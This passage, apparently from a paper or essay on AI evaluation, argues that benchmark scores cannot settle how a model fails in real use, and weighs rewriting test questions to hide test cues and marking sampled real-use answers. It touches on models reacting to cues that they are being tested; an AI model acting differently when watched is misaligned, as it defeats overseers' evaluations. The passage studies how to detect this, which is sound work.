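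The correlation of 0.9 is a guess, and no number of benchmark questions can improve it. The same problem arises in Young's proof, where data from one condition never reduce the uncertainty about another. Rewriting some questions to look less like tests can show whether the model responds to obvious cues, though it may also respond to cues the tester missed. Marking a random sample of answers from real use gives direct evidence about f in that condition, but rare failures again require a very large sample.
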